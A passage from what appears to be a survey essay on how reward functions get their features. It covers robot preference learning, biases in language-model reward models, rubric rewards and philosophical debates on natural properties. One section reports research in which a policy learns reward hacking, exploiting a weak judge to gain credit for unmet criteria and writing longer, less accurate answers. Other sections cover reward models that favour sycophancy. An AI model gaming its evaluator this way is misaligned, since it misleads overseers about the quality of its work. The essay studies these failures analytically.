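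They also hid a relevant feature, the food on the spoon, from the reward network. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network's input included the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the food in its own input, so the robot could manage without the feature as long as its reward took the food into account.

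Scratching was different, since the network had every input it needed. A scratch counted only if the arm touched the right place, moved far enough from its last contact and didn't press too hard. The network did not learn this combination even with more data or when it was made larger. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single input recording whether the robot had just scratched successfully. This input is a traditional hand-made feature, which someone who already understood the task had to supply.

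When Tien and colleagues simulated a rater who chose by noisy rationality, the resulting behaviour was far poorer than with a perfect rater, even though accuracy on held-out comparisons was at least as high. This is compatible with the proof by Skalse and colleagues that noise reveals how far apart two clips are in value, because that proof assumes unlimited data and every possible comparison, and Tien and colleagues had neither.

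The experiment used simulated raters and a set of comparisons fixed in advance, so it can't show how often the same failures would occur if people could see and judge the spinning arm. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting such judgements during training. They also tried penalising the robot for straying from the situations in the training data, but this made performance worse.

Later work called this failure reward confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats it as one case of a broader problem and cites CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end during training. Programs trained on the game may learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. As Tien and colleagues point out, such failures can happen even when the reward during training is correct, so good features in the reward do not prevent all of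 them.

### Teaching a feature by hand

If someone who understands the task has to supply the missing feature, the robot's user could do it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, which builds on the misfit test. When a correction produces a low β, the robot stops and asks the user to teach it a feature.

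To teach "over the laptop", the person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where the feature value is highest, and moves it away until the feature no longer applies. The recorded path is called a feature trace. The person only has to make sure that the value keeps falling along the path, and doesn't have to give any numbers. From a few traces that start at different heights and go in different directions, a neural network learns a function φ that gives each state a feature value. For any two states on a trace, the earlier one should have the higher value, and the network learns this order through the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to feature values instead of rewards.

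Another term in the training moves all the starting states towards the same high value and all the end states towards the same low value. In the experiments, a trace had 31 states on average, which gives 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces give more than 4,000. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the push that it could not explain to adjust the weight.

The researchers compared this with deep IRL, in which a neural network learns a reward directly from raw readings, here the positions of the robot's joints and the nearby objects. In three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third, and deep IRL also received the two known features. When an expert taught the robot, the new method came closer to the true reward than deep IRL at every amount of data, although deep IRL had more data points to learn from. The deep network learned roughly where the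 laptop or the person was, but not how to weigh distance from them against the other feature.

The robot then learned one, two or three features from scratch. It received up to ten traces per feature and between one and three full demonstrations, while deep IRL received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. With one simple feature, deep IRL eventually learned a good reward too. With two or three, the taught features led to better movements than deep IRL did.

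Twelve novices with technical backgrounds were less successful at teaching the features, which they did by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse because of the pandemic. Their features were much better than random ones, and when only one feature was missing, the rewards built with them were still better than those from deep IRL. This advantage disappeared when the robot had to build the whole reward from novices' features. Deep IRL had the benefit of an expert's demonstrations on a real arm, but the result also suggests that errors in several taught features add up.

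The researchers still made two choices that the method did not automate. They gave the network either positions or orientations, depending on the feature, because the two were correlated in the traces and the network had trouble learning from both together. They also told the novices which features to teach, but a person who wants the robot to move "comfortably" may not know where a trace for comfort should start.

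### Features from demonstrations, similarity and practice

Other researchers have tried to obtain features without asking anyone to name them. The earliest attempts used the demonstrations. In 2010, Sergey Levine, Zoran Popović and Vladlen Koltun built new features by joining simple ones with a logical "and". Bobu and colleagues write that this worked well for discrete states but did not suit continuous ones, and that it still needed hand-made simple features.

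The following year, Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the logical rules with a kernel. Apart from a scale factor, it scores the similarity of two states as

exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²),

where xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the values of feature i in the two states. The method learns each λᵢ from the demonstrations. If two states differ only by 2 units in some feature, their similarity is about 0.14 when that feature's λ is 1, and exactly 1 when it is 0. A feature with a λ of zero therefore has no influence on the reward.

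Their main example was a driver who goes fast except near police cars. A weighted sum of speed and distance to the police can't represent this, because it gives extra speed the same value everywhere. The kernel method learned the rule from a person's demonstrations, while the 2010 method and a linear method didn't. In a grid of coloured objects where only two colours mattered, its performance also fell less than theirs as the researchers added irrelevant colours. The kernel method could select and combine features from the list it received, but it could not have constructed distance to the police if that feature had been missing from the list.

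In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three robot movements at a time and asked them directly which two were most alike. A network then learns to turn each movement into a short list of numbers, so that the chosen pair is close together and the third movement is further away. For example, two paths may look quite different but both stay close to the table and far from the laptop. If the person calls them similar, the network learns to disregard their other differences. Engineers can then learn each user's reward as a function of these numbers, using that user's own comparisons.

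In simulation, the true reward was a weighted sum of four features, such as the distance to a laptop and the tilt of a cup. For a simulated arm with 2,037 raw inputs, the network learned almost nothing from 100 similarity questions. With 1,000 questions, its features predicted the true ones better, and led to more accurate rewards, than features learned by any of the alternatives. One alternative was to train the network on comparisons from users with various preferences and hope that good features would emerge. The resulting network often did worse than one with random, untrained features. Bobu and colleagues suggest that training on preferences picks up features that merely accompany the important ones, as in the experiments of Tien and colleagues, and that misleading initial features are harder to correct than random ones.

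Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each about an arm moving near a table and a laptop. The features learned from their answers were about twice as accurate as random ones. The learned rewards also predicted people's preferences better, including those of people whose similarity answers the researchers had left out, although the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. The researchers had explained beforehand that the distances to the table and laptop were what mattered, but some participants still found it hard to decide whether a difference in one outweighed a difference in the other. Similarity judgements may therefore already depend on how much each feature matters to the person, and Bobu and colleagues concede that the questions may not be neutral between preferences.

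A program can also learn features from practice. In *Basis for Intentions*, Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) first train a program on many tasks in the same environment, each with a known reward. One network learns features φ that all the tasks share, and each task gets its own weights w, so that φ·w predicts its reward. A second network learns successor features, the discounted totals of φ that the program will collect from each state and action onwards. These play the same role as Abbeel and Ng's feature totals, and multiplying them by the weights gives the action values. When the program later observes an expert with an unknown goal, it keeps φ fixed, starts with random weights and adjusts them, together with the successor features, until they explain the expert's actions.

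On a grid and two driving simulations, the method needed fewer than 100 demonstrations and recovered the expert's reward up to ten times more accurately than earlier methods that used pre-training. The gain depends on the practice tasks, because φ can represent only the kinds of reward that those tasks required. If no practice task penalised frightening a cyclist, φ may be unable to represent that penalty, and the program will fit a driver's caution near cyclists using other features. Designers therefore still choose the features indirectly when they choose the practice tasks.

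### Masks from a language model

Language models have since become another source of judgement about what matters. Engineers have used them to turn an instruction into a complete reward function. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses one only to decide which parts of a robot's input are relevant. The robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and its state consists of 19 numbers for positions and orientations. Each demonstration comes with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, and returns a mask, a list that marks each number as relevant or irrelevant.

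The obvious use of a mask is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. Hwang and colleagues instead change each supposedly irrelevant number at random during training and penalise the reward network if its output changes:

penalty = λ · Σ (1 − mⱼ) · |R(s with number j changed) − R(s)|,

where mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if not. If the mask is wrong, the demonstrations can still outweigh the penalty, whereas no amount of data can bring back a number that the robot never sees.

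In simulation, the true rewards combined five features, each of which the user could want more of, want less of or not care about. The researchers scored a learned reward by how often it picked the better of two movements. Their method did well with as few as five demonstrations per user preference. An earlier method, which also received the instructions but used no masks, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. Setting the masked numbers to zero worked with perfect masks but did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

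Vague instructions, such as "Stay away" with no mention of what to avoid, were the main source of bad masks. Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked it to use the difference between the paths to infer what the person meant. Its answers included the right meaning 76% of the time. The table shows mask quality for rewards that depended on a single feature.

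| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |

Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers GPT-4o marked were irrelevant. Marking too many reduces efficiency somewhat but keeps the true reward among the candidates. Missing a relevant number is more serious, and clarification did not reduce those misses. Newer language models may well make fewer mistakes, but no model can recover information missing from both the instruction and the movement.

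The researchers also tested the method on a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts. They used each learned reward to choose among recorded movements and measured how far the chosen movement fell short of the best one. With masks from the language model, the shortfall was 45% smaller than with the earlier method, and with perfect masks it was 59% smaller. Hwang and colleagues note that they tested only fairly constrained tasks.

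A mask addresses the problem that Tien and colleagues found, in which a reward depends on inputs it should ignore. It can't address the problem in Lavaland, because it only removes inputs from a list the engineers have already written. The 19 numbers describe the arm, the table, the laptop and the person. If the user is moving the mug slowly to avoid waking a cat, the language model has no input to mark as relevant.

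## What reward models for language models respond to

The robots in those experiments had a written list of inputs, even if it was too long or too short. A reward model for a chatbot has no such list. Its input is text, and no number in that text records whether an answer is true or kind. Engineers therefore start from a language model that already predicts text well and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a single score. For a prompt x and an answer y, the score is

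r(x, y) = w·h(x, y),

where h is the list of numbers, usually a few thousand, that the network computes by the end of the answer, and w holds the weights of the new layer. Training fits w, and usually the network that computes h as well, to people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry formula as before.

This looks like a linear reward, except that nobody chose the features. Some of the earlier ambiguities also shrink, because a single prompt and answer have no later states. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that potential shaping then only adds the same number to every answer to a given prompt, which is harmless unless someone compares scores across prompts. A more serious ambiguity remains because two answers usually differ in length, tone, layout and content at once, and the rater's choice does not show which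 difference mattered.

### What pre-training contributes

If h takes the place of chosen features, reward models with different starting networks should generalise differently from the same comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that they do. They took ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, and used each to score every item in its vocabulary as a reply to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while the Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills". The underlying language models already differed in the same way before training on comparisons.

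Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical settings and the same 77,000 comparisons. The gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with varying amounts of data, it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to counteract this gap. Even that amount did not close the gap between either model and one built on Alibaba's Qwen. One-word replies are a narrow test, but the results show that the starting network influences the scores where the comparisons do not determine them.

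The representation therefore acts more like a prior than like a short list of features. It contains features that people would want in a reward. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward from sparse features of a pre-trained model and lists ten prominent ones for a test of truthfulness, four of which concern whether a statement is correct. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports features for ethical considerations and for mathematical reasoning. But the representation also registers length, flattery and confidence, and its form does not stop training from giving them weight.

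### From length to readable features

Length was the first of these unwanted influences to attract much attention. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Singhal and colleagues that reward models often give long answers high scores whether or not they are helpful. This error arises because better answers often say more, so length and quality are confounded in the comparisons.

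Correcting reward models' bias toward long answers has proved difficult. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words. A model that ignored length would pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded. An older model picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, picked it more often when it was short, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

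All five models also penalised doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. To correct this, the researchers calculated the average difference in h between hedged and direct answers, scaled it to a direction p of length 1, and removed that direction before scoring:

h′ = h − (p·h)p.

This substantially reduced the penalty on doubt, and the same method worked for length and answer order. It did not work well for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) or for the reward models' sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models. Some unwanted features therefore lie close to a single direction in the representation, while others are entangled with many other features.

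These tests require someone to suspect a feature in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for features in the comparisons without specifying any beforehand. They first turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder expresses this difference in terms of 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a second one checks the description on new pairs. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

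They applied the method to seven datasets. LMArena contains votes from a public website where users compare chatbots, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to start conversations about values. The Reddit data come from users' votes on replies.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
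|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

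The readable features predicted people's choices with a score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766. Averaged over the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. So a few dozen features account for most of what a reward model can predict about these choices. The figures apply only to matters of taste and judgement, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, and embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

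The features also correspond to reasons that people give. Some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive ones. Movva and colleagues report that their method finds more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), an earlier method that compresses comparisons into written principles.

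Some of the weights would mislead a reward model. Sustainability, for example, carries a large penalty, but when the researchers read the examples, they found that the topic was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to sustainability is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of Community Alignment's raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant. The regression controls for length but not for relevance, and Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure any of their features causes people's choices.

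The answers raters choose between also limit what the data can show. PRISM used answers from 21 language models, which differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and those differed more in content. If both answers in every pair assume secular values, the comparisons can't show whether raters prefer traditional ones, however many raters take part. Datasets can also conflict: flippant jokes raise an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF, so a reward model trained on a mixture gets contradictory evidence about the same feature.

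Raters sometimes have a clear preference that developers don't want. LMArena's voters tend to choose unsafe answers over refusals, and a reward model trained on their votes picked the safe answer only 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. Movva and colleagues used their method to find the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then made their own decision to reverse the votes on those pairs. The figure rose to 46.2%, with no loss on other tests.

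### Reward models that agree until someone uses them

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models trained on the same comparisons can differ. They pre-trained the same language model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy on the same comparisons. For the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the 25 largest models scored nearly the same on the usual test, accuracy on held-out comparisons, with an average of 69.2% and a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

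When Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, two models from different pre-training runs chose different answers more than half the time. Other models from the same run as the chooser gave its choices higher scores than models from different runs did, so much of the disagreement came from the representations learned in pre-training. The disagreement grew when the researchers trained a policy to maximise one model's score, because training moved the policy towards answers unlike those in the comparisons used to train the reward models.

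If two reward models rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, we know at least one is wrong even without knowing the true reward. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because models with similar training can make the same mistake. Combining the scores of five reward models produced better policies than using one, especially when the five came from separate pre-training runs. But chatbots trained this way still overused formulaic answer formats, because all five models rewarded them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as more reward models are combined, their independent errors cancel and the policy approaches the one that is best for their average reward, including any error they share.

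Even reward models that rank every pair identically can lead to different policies. Engineers usually penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point π₀, and with a penalty of strength λ the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ).

Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and λ is 1. The better answer ends up with a probability of 73% if the scores are 0 and 1, and above 99% if they are 0 and 5. In the experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a perfectly accurate reward model that gave the policy's answers nearly equal scores produced a worse policy than less accurate models did. A reward model's score on the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) is a good predictor of how well it picks the best of several answers. How well it works in training also depends on whether it and the policy descend from the same language model.

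Attempts to remove a known bias can run into the same problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token in the answer. The answers became shorter, but the penalty also made them more confident and reduced accuracy on open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect appeared without the penalty. Length and confidence both raise the score, so when the penalty reduced the reward for length, training made the answers more confident instead.

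A test on existing answers could not have revealed this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, one that moves the bias to another feature and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on a fixed set of test answers, even if the tester knows the true reward of each answer. The trained policy produces answers outside the test set, and the test does not constrain their scores, just as the scores of the unvisited rooms were unconstrained. The remedy is to train a policy on the corrected reward and then measure several features of its answers, along with their quality. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none had reported enough evidence of this kind to show that a bias was gone.

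### Putting named features back

Some researchers have returned to rewards made of features with names. In many recent systems these are the criteria of a rubric, a checklist for judging answers. A language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) writes it, is

R(x, y) = Σ wₖ·sₖ(x, y) / Σ wₖ,

where sₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if not, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. This is a linear reward again. A pre-trained network still measures the features, but people can read the list and change the weights.

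Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built such a reward from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models. They turned the document into 329 criteria and used the 89 that varied in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. Three open language models scored and ranked candidate answers with the constitution as a guide, and the researchers estimated the weights from these rankings. The reward based on Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. Because sycophancy was a named criterion, the researchers could see the error and replace the weight with a penalty. The trained models' ratings of a poem or proof then depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it, and the improvement extended to kinds of text not in the training data.

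In a second experiment, Gaebler and colleagues tested what the features exclude. They altered comparisons about job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes, then trained ordinary and rubric-based reward models on them. As they altered more comparisons, the policies trained with ordinary reward models recommended more stereotypical jobs and films, while those trained with rubrics barely changed. The rubric had a criterion for treating people differently because of their sex, but none that recorded which sex benefited, so no weight on that criterion could make the reward favour the stereotype. For the same reason, the copying reward was impossible in the house when warmth was the only feature. The protection is incomplete because other criteria may correlate with the stereotype.

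*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) combines a text embedding with four measured features, including length and refusal. Adding named features in this way makes their influence easier to inspect, but the model can still represent any reward that it could represent with the embedding alone.

Gaebler and colleagues used their reward only to select answers from a fixed set, then trained the models on those answers. The results are less encouraging when a policy can search for new ways to satisfy a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. One language model judged the answers during training, and three stronger ones checked its judgements afterwards.

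With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the policy learned to exploit errors in the features themselves. Among medical criteria that the judge newly credited the policy with meeting, the share that all three stronger models judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often accepted an answer that met only one of two requirements, or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

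A stronger judge did not solve the other problem, that the rubrics left things out. The three checking models favoured the policy trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but favoured the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing the facts a good answer should include is far easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The policy wrote longer answers with more claims, more of which were wrong.

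Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts this pattern for omitted attributes, though the evidence for the cause is only correlational. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), changing only how the scores were combined shifted the reversal in medicine and dialogue, so the scoring formula may be at fault as well as the list of criteria. Researchers are trying several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out criteria at random during training, and describes how to measure the gap between the training judge and a stronger one. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the policy's errors while preserving what the original rubric was meant to require. That should help with loosely worded criteria, but the revised rubric could still omit a concern that was missing from the original.

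### Inferring a language model's own reward

IRL can also start from a language model's answers and infer the reward that its training instilled. The copying reward returns here in a new form. For any two language models π₁ and π₂, Christian and colleagues note that a reward based on

log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x))

would turn the first model into the second if engineers trained the first to maximise it with a suitable penalty for change. This holds whatever the second model writes, even nonsense. The formula is useful for describing how two models differ, which is how Christian and colleagues used it, but it does not explain the difference.

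In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) narrowed the possible rewards by requiring the reward to be a linear function of a fixed representation, the average of a language model's internal states across the answer. To test the method against a known reward, they trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired each trained model's continuations of prompts with the original model's, treated the trained model's as preferred, and inferred the reward from these pairs.

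Bou and colleagues used Bayesian IRL and split the data into five rounds, with the probability distribution over the weights after each round serving as the prior for the next. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the inferred reward predicted the pairs about equally well with one round (76%) and with five (75%). But when they trained the original model on the reward from the first round, it produced fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true classifier. As in the robot experiments of Tien and colleagues, accuracy on comparisons was not enough to tell which reward was safe to maximise.

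When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, uncertainty about the reward also identified the affected answers far better than the toxicity score did. Bou and colleagues take the shrinking distribution as evidence that the ambiguity was disappearing. This is hard to judge, because their approximation treats the weights as independent and can therefore shrink while the ambiguity remains when features are confounded. Suppose an observer of the house begins with an uncertainty of 1 in each of the weights on warmth and brightness, and the behaviour fixes their sum to within 0.1. Exact inference leaves each weight uncertain by about 0.7, since only the sum is known, but the approximation gives an uncertainty of 0.1 for each.

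The training runs are stronger evidence, but Bou and colleagues could interpret them only because they had the true classifier for comparison. Someone auditing a chatbot whose training is secret has no such comparison. They can still check whether an inferred reward predicts new answers, change one property of an answer to see whether the score moves, and train another model on the reward to see whether it produces nonsense. Any of these tests can expose a bad reward, but a reward that passes them all may still differ from the true one on untested answers. For example, a reward for harmless text and a reward for text that a particular classifier labels harmless will look identical until a test includes harmful text that the classifier misses.

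## The case that good features are facts about the world

In nearly all of these experiments, someone's judgement shaped the features. If some ways of describing the world are better than others regardless of what anyone wants, an observer could find good features by studying the world and would need a person's behaviour only to learn the weights. Philosophers, economists and machine learning researchers have defended versions of this position, but they disagree about what makes one description better than another.

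### Bizarre desires that fit behaviour

David Lewis posed a very general form of the reward inference problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Inverse reinforcement learning is easier in one respect, because it usually assumes that Karl knows how his environment works, so the observer only has to infer what he wants.

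Nine years later, Lewis (1983) argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that Karl's behaviour would not settle what he desires, even if we knew what he would do after any possible evidence. The argument uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, including everything Karl will never see. An interpretation of Karl gives each world a probability C and a desirability V. It fits if, whatever evidence he receives, he does something that C and V together rank at least as high as any alternative. We can group the worlds that are alike in Karl's evidence and behaviour. The fit depends only on each group's total probability and average desirability, so it doesn't change if we swap the numbers of any two worlds within a group.

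Suppose Karl can't affect some strangers in a distant town and will never learn anything about them. He thinks there is a 90% chance that they are warm and a 10% chance that they are freezing. He values their being warm at 1 and their freezing at 0, so the expected value is 0.9. If we swap both the probabilities and the values, he thinks there is a 90% chance that they are freezing, and he values that at 1. The expected value is still 0.9 and Karl behaves as before, but he now expects the strangers to be freezing and hopes that they are.

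Holding Karl's beliefs fixed doesn't solve the problem. If he thinks the strangers are 90% likely to be warm, values of 0 for warm and 9 for freezing also average 0.9. In the terms of the earlier proofs, V is a free reward table with one entry per possible world, and this change is an S′-redistribution, which moves reward between possible outcomes while preserving the average.

Lewis compares two desires. The first is for a long life. The second is also for a long life, unless one was born on a Monday, in which case it is for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Someone who knows she was born on a Tuesday will make the same choices with either desire. A free table can represent both, because its entries for people born on Mondays can take any values. A linear reward whose only feature is length of life can't represent the second.

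In 1974, Lewis used a principle of charity to rule out interpretations that give people odd desires. He argued that we should interpret Karl, the person we are trying to understand, as wanting what he ought to want. In our opinion, "he ought to desire what we desire", or what we would have desired in his place. Lewis allowed for differences in upbringing, since Karl may have learned to like raw eel. He answered the objection that this is only our opinion by asking whether we should use an opinion we don't hold.

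This version makes the interpreter's own desires the standard. The 1983 version adds a constraint that does not refer to the interpreter. Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that the more natural ones figure in laws of nature and make things objectively similar. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* gives the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would have considered much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. The desire about Mondays concerns a patchwork property like the second, so we should not attribute it to anyone without special evidence.

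Lewis borrowed an example from Saul Kripke, in which "quadding" two numbers means adding them if both are small but answering 5 if either exceeds some bound. A pupil who has only ever worked with small numbers has done nothing to show that she means to add rather than quadd. Lewis answered that addition is the default interpretation because quaddition is more complicated by one "or". Naturalness therefore works like a prior that evidence can override. The pupil could still intend to quadd, but she would have to say or think something that made addition a poor interpretation of her.

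Lewis held that properties are natural independently of people's interest in them. He also held that naturalness is part of what makes something the content of a desire, so an interpretation full of patchwork properties is wrong even if no behaviour could expose the error. An engineer needs only the weaker claim that most human desires concern fairly natural properties, which, unlike Lewis's claim, could turn out to be false.

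### Degenerate rewards that naturalness allows

In their proofs about simplicity, Mindermann and Armstrong measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of a computer program, which depends on the programming language. Lewis had met the same difficulty with laws of nature. Any theory becomes simple if we invent a predicate F that applies to everything in exactly those worlds where the theory is true, because we can then state the whole theory as "everything is F". Lewis therefore proposed comparing theories only in a vocabulary that refers to perfectly natural properties. If such a vocabulary exists, facts about the world determine the language in which to measure simplicity.

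Even then, the sensible explanation of a person is not preferred, because the minus signs that reverse both the planner and the reward are short in any reasonable vocabulary. A weight of zero on a natural feature is also as natural as a weight of 1. How natural the copying reward is depends on the behaviour. In the house, "move if in room 1, or stay if in room 2" can be paraphrased naturally as "end up in room 2". For a person who takes a winding route through a hundred rooms, the list of actions may have no natural paraphrase, and the copying reward then scores much worse on naturalness.

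A desire can be odd even if its object isn't a patchwork of unrelated things. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) quotes Lewis's 1994 remark that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". Mud is about as natural as soup, so Lewis needed a separate limit on what people can want for its own sake. Elliott distinguishes three limits in Lewis's work, which concern basic desires, the hypotheses people find plausible before seeing evidence, and the naturalness of what they believe and want. He doesn't think the naturalness limit is especially essential to the theory. He compares the three limits to the choice of a unit and a zero point for temperature, which picks one scale from many that record the same facts. This comparison makes them look more like conventions than discoveries, although Lewis regarded naturalness itself as objective.

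Another difficulty is that people care about privacy, promises and money, which would take enormous definitions in terms of charge and mass, while many pointless properties have shorter ones. Lewis made naturalness a matter of degree for this kind of reason, because any language has words for properties that are far from perfectly natural. But he left no method for calculating the degree, so an observer who wanted to rank "privacy" against "number of left shoes within a mile" would have to rely on judgement.

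### Grue, and the value of natural properties

Nelson Goodman raised the underlying problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* in 1955. An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

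Rewards can have features like this too. Let "warm-then-cold" equal the warmth of a room until the end of 2026, and 1 minus its warmth afterwards. If the observer watches the house throughout 2026, a weight of 1 on this feature fits the person's behaviour exactly as well as a weight of 1 on warmth. But in January 2027, a machine that maximised the warm-then-cold reward would take the person to the cold room.

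The definition of "warm-then-cold" mentions a date, which can make it seem needlessly complicated. Goodman answered the same objection to grue by arguing that which terms need a date depends on which terms we start with. Someone who grew up with "warm-then-cold" and its opposite, "cold-then-warm", would need a date to define "warm", because a warm room is "warm-then-cold" until the end of 2026 and "cold-then-warm" afterwards.

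Goodman preferred green to grue because people have long used "green", but not "grue", to make predictions. He called predicates with such a history entrenched. Lewis and Goodman would both tell an observer to use warmth, but for different reasons. If Lewis is right, a scientist could discover good features that no human language has a word for. Human text is a good place to look for features if Goodman is right, because it records which words people have relied on. The features of a pre-trained language model would then be good partly because of their human origin.

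Shamik Dasgupta revived the dispute in 2018 with an objection that Sider (2022) sets out and tries to answer in *Dasgupta's Detonation*. Dasgupta asks why anyone should prefer natural properties, even if they differ objectively from the rest. We can define "shmatural" properties, which are related to natural ones as grue is to green, and imagine people who value descriptions in shmatural terms. Replying that desires are by definition about natural properties doesn't help, because those people could define "shmesires", which are about shmatural ones. In the abstract for a talk, *Realism and the Absence of Value*, Dasgupta suggested returning to something like Goodman's view that the world is "a structureless mess onto which we project our own ...".

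Sider agrees that anyone who believes in natural properties has to explain their value, and argues that a better account of objectivity makes this possible. Whether a cocktail of sour apple liqueur is a martini, for example, isn't objective, because people could have used "martini" a little more strictly for the same purpose, and the answer would have changed. A change of meaning matters to this test only if the word still serves the same purpose, which "martini" wouldn't if a community used it for cows. A defender of natural properties therefore doesn't have to worry about every alternative vocabulary that a critic can invent.

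The dispute matters even to an observer who only wants good predictions. A feature like "warm-then-cold" will fail visibly in January, but the machine will already have acted on it by then, and the failure will not rule out a similar feature with a later date. Sider describes people who become more convinced that the next raven won't be black each time they see a black one, and whose repeated failures only increase their confidence. Experience can't correct them without some prior view about which patterns are worth extending. In practice nobody proposes features like "warm-then-cold", so the dispute matters less for ruling them out than for deciding where to look for new features.

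### Lancaster's theory of goods

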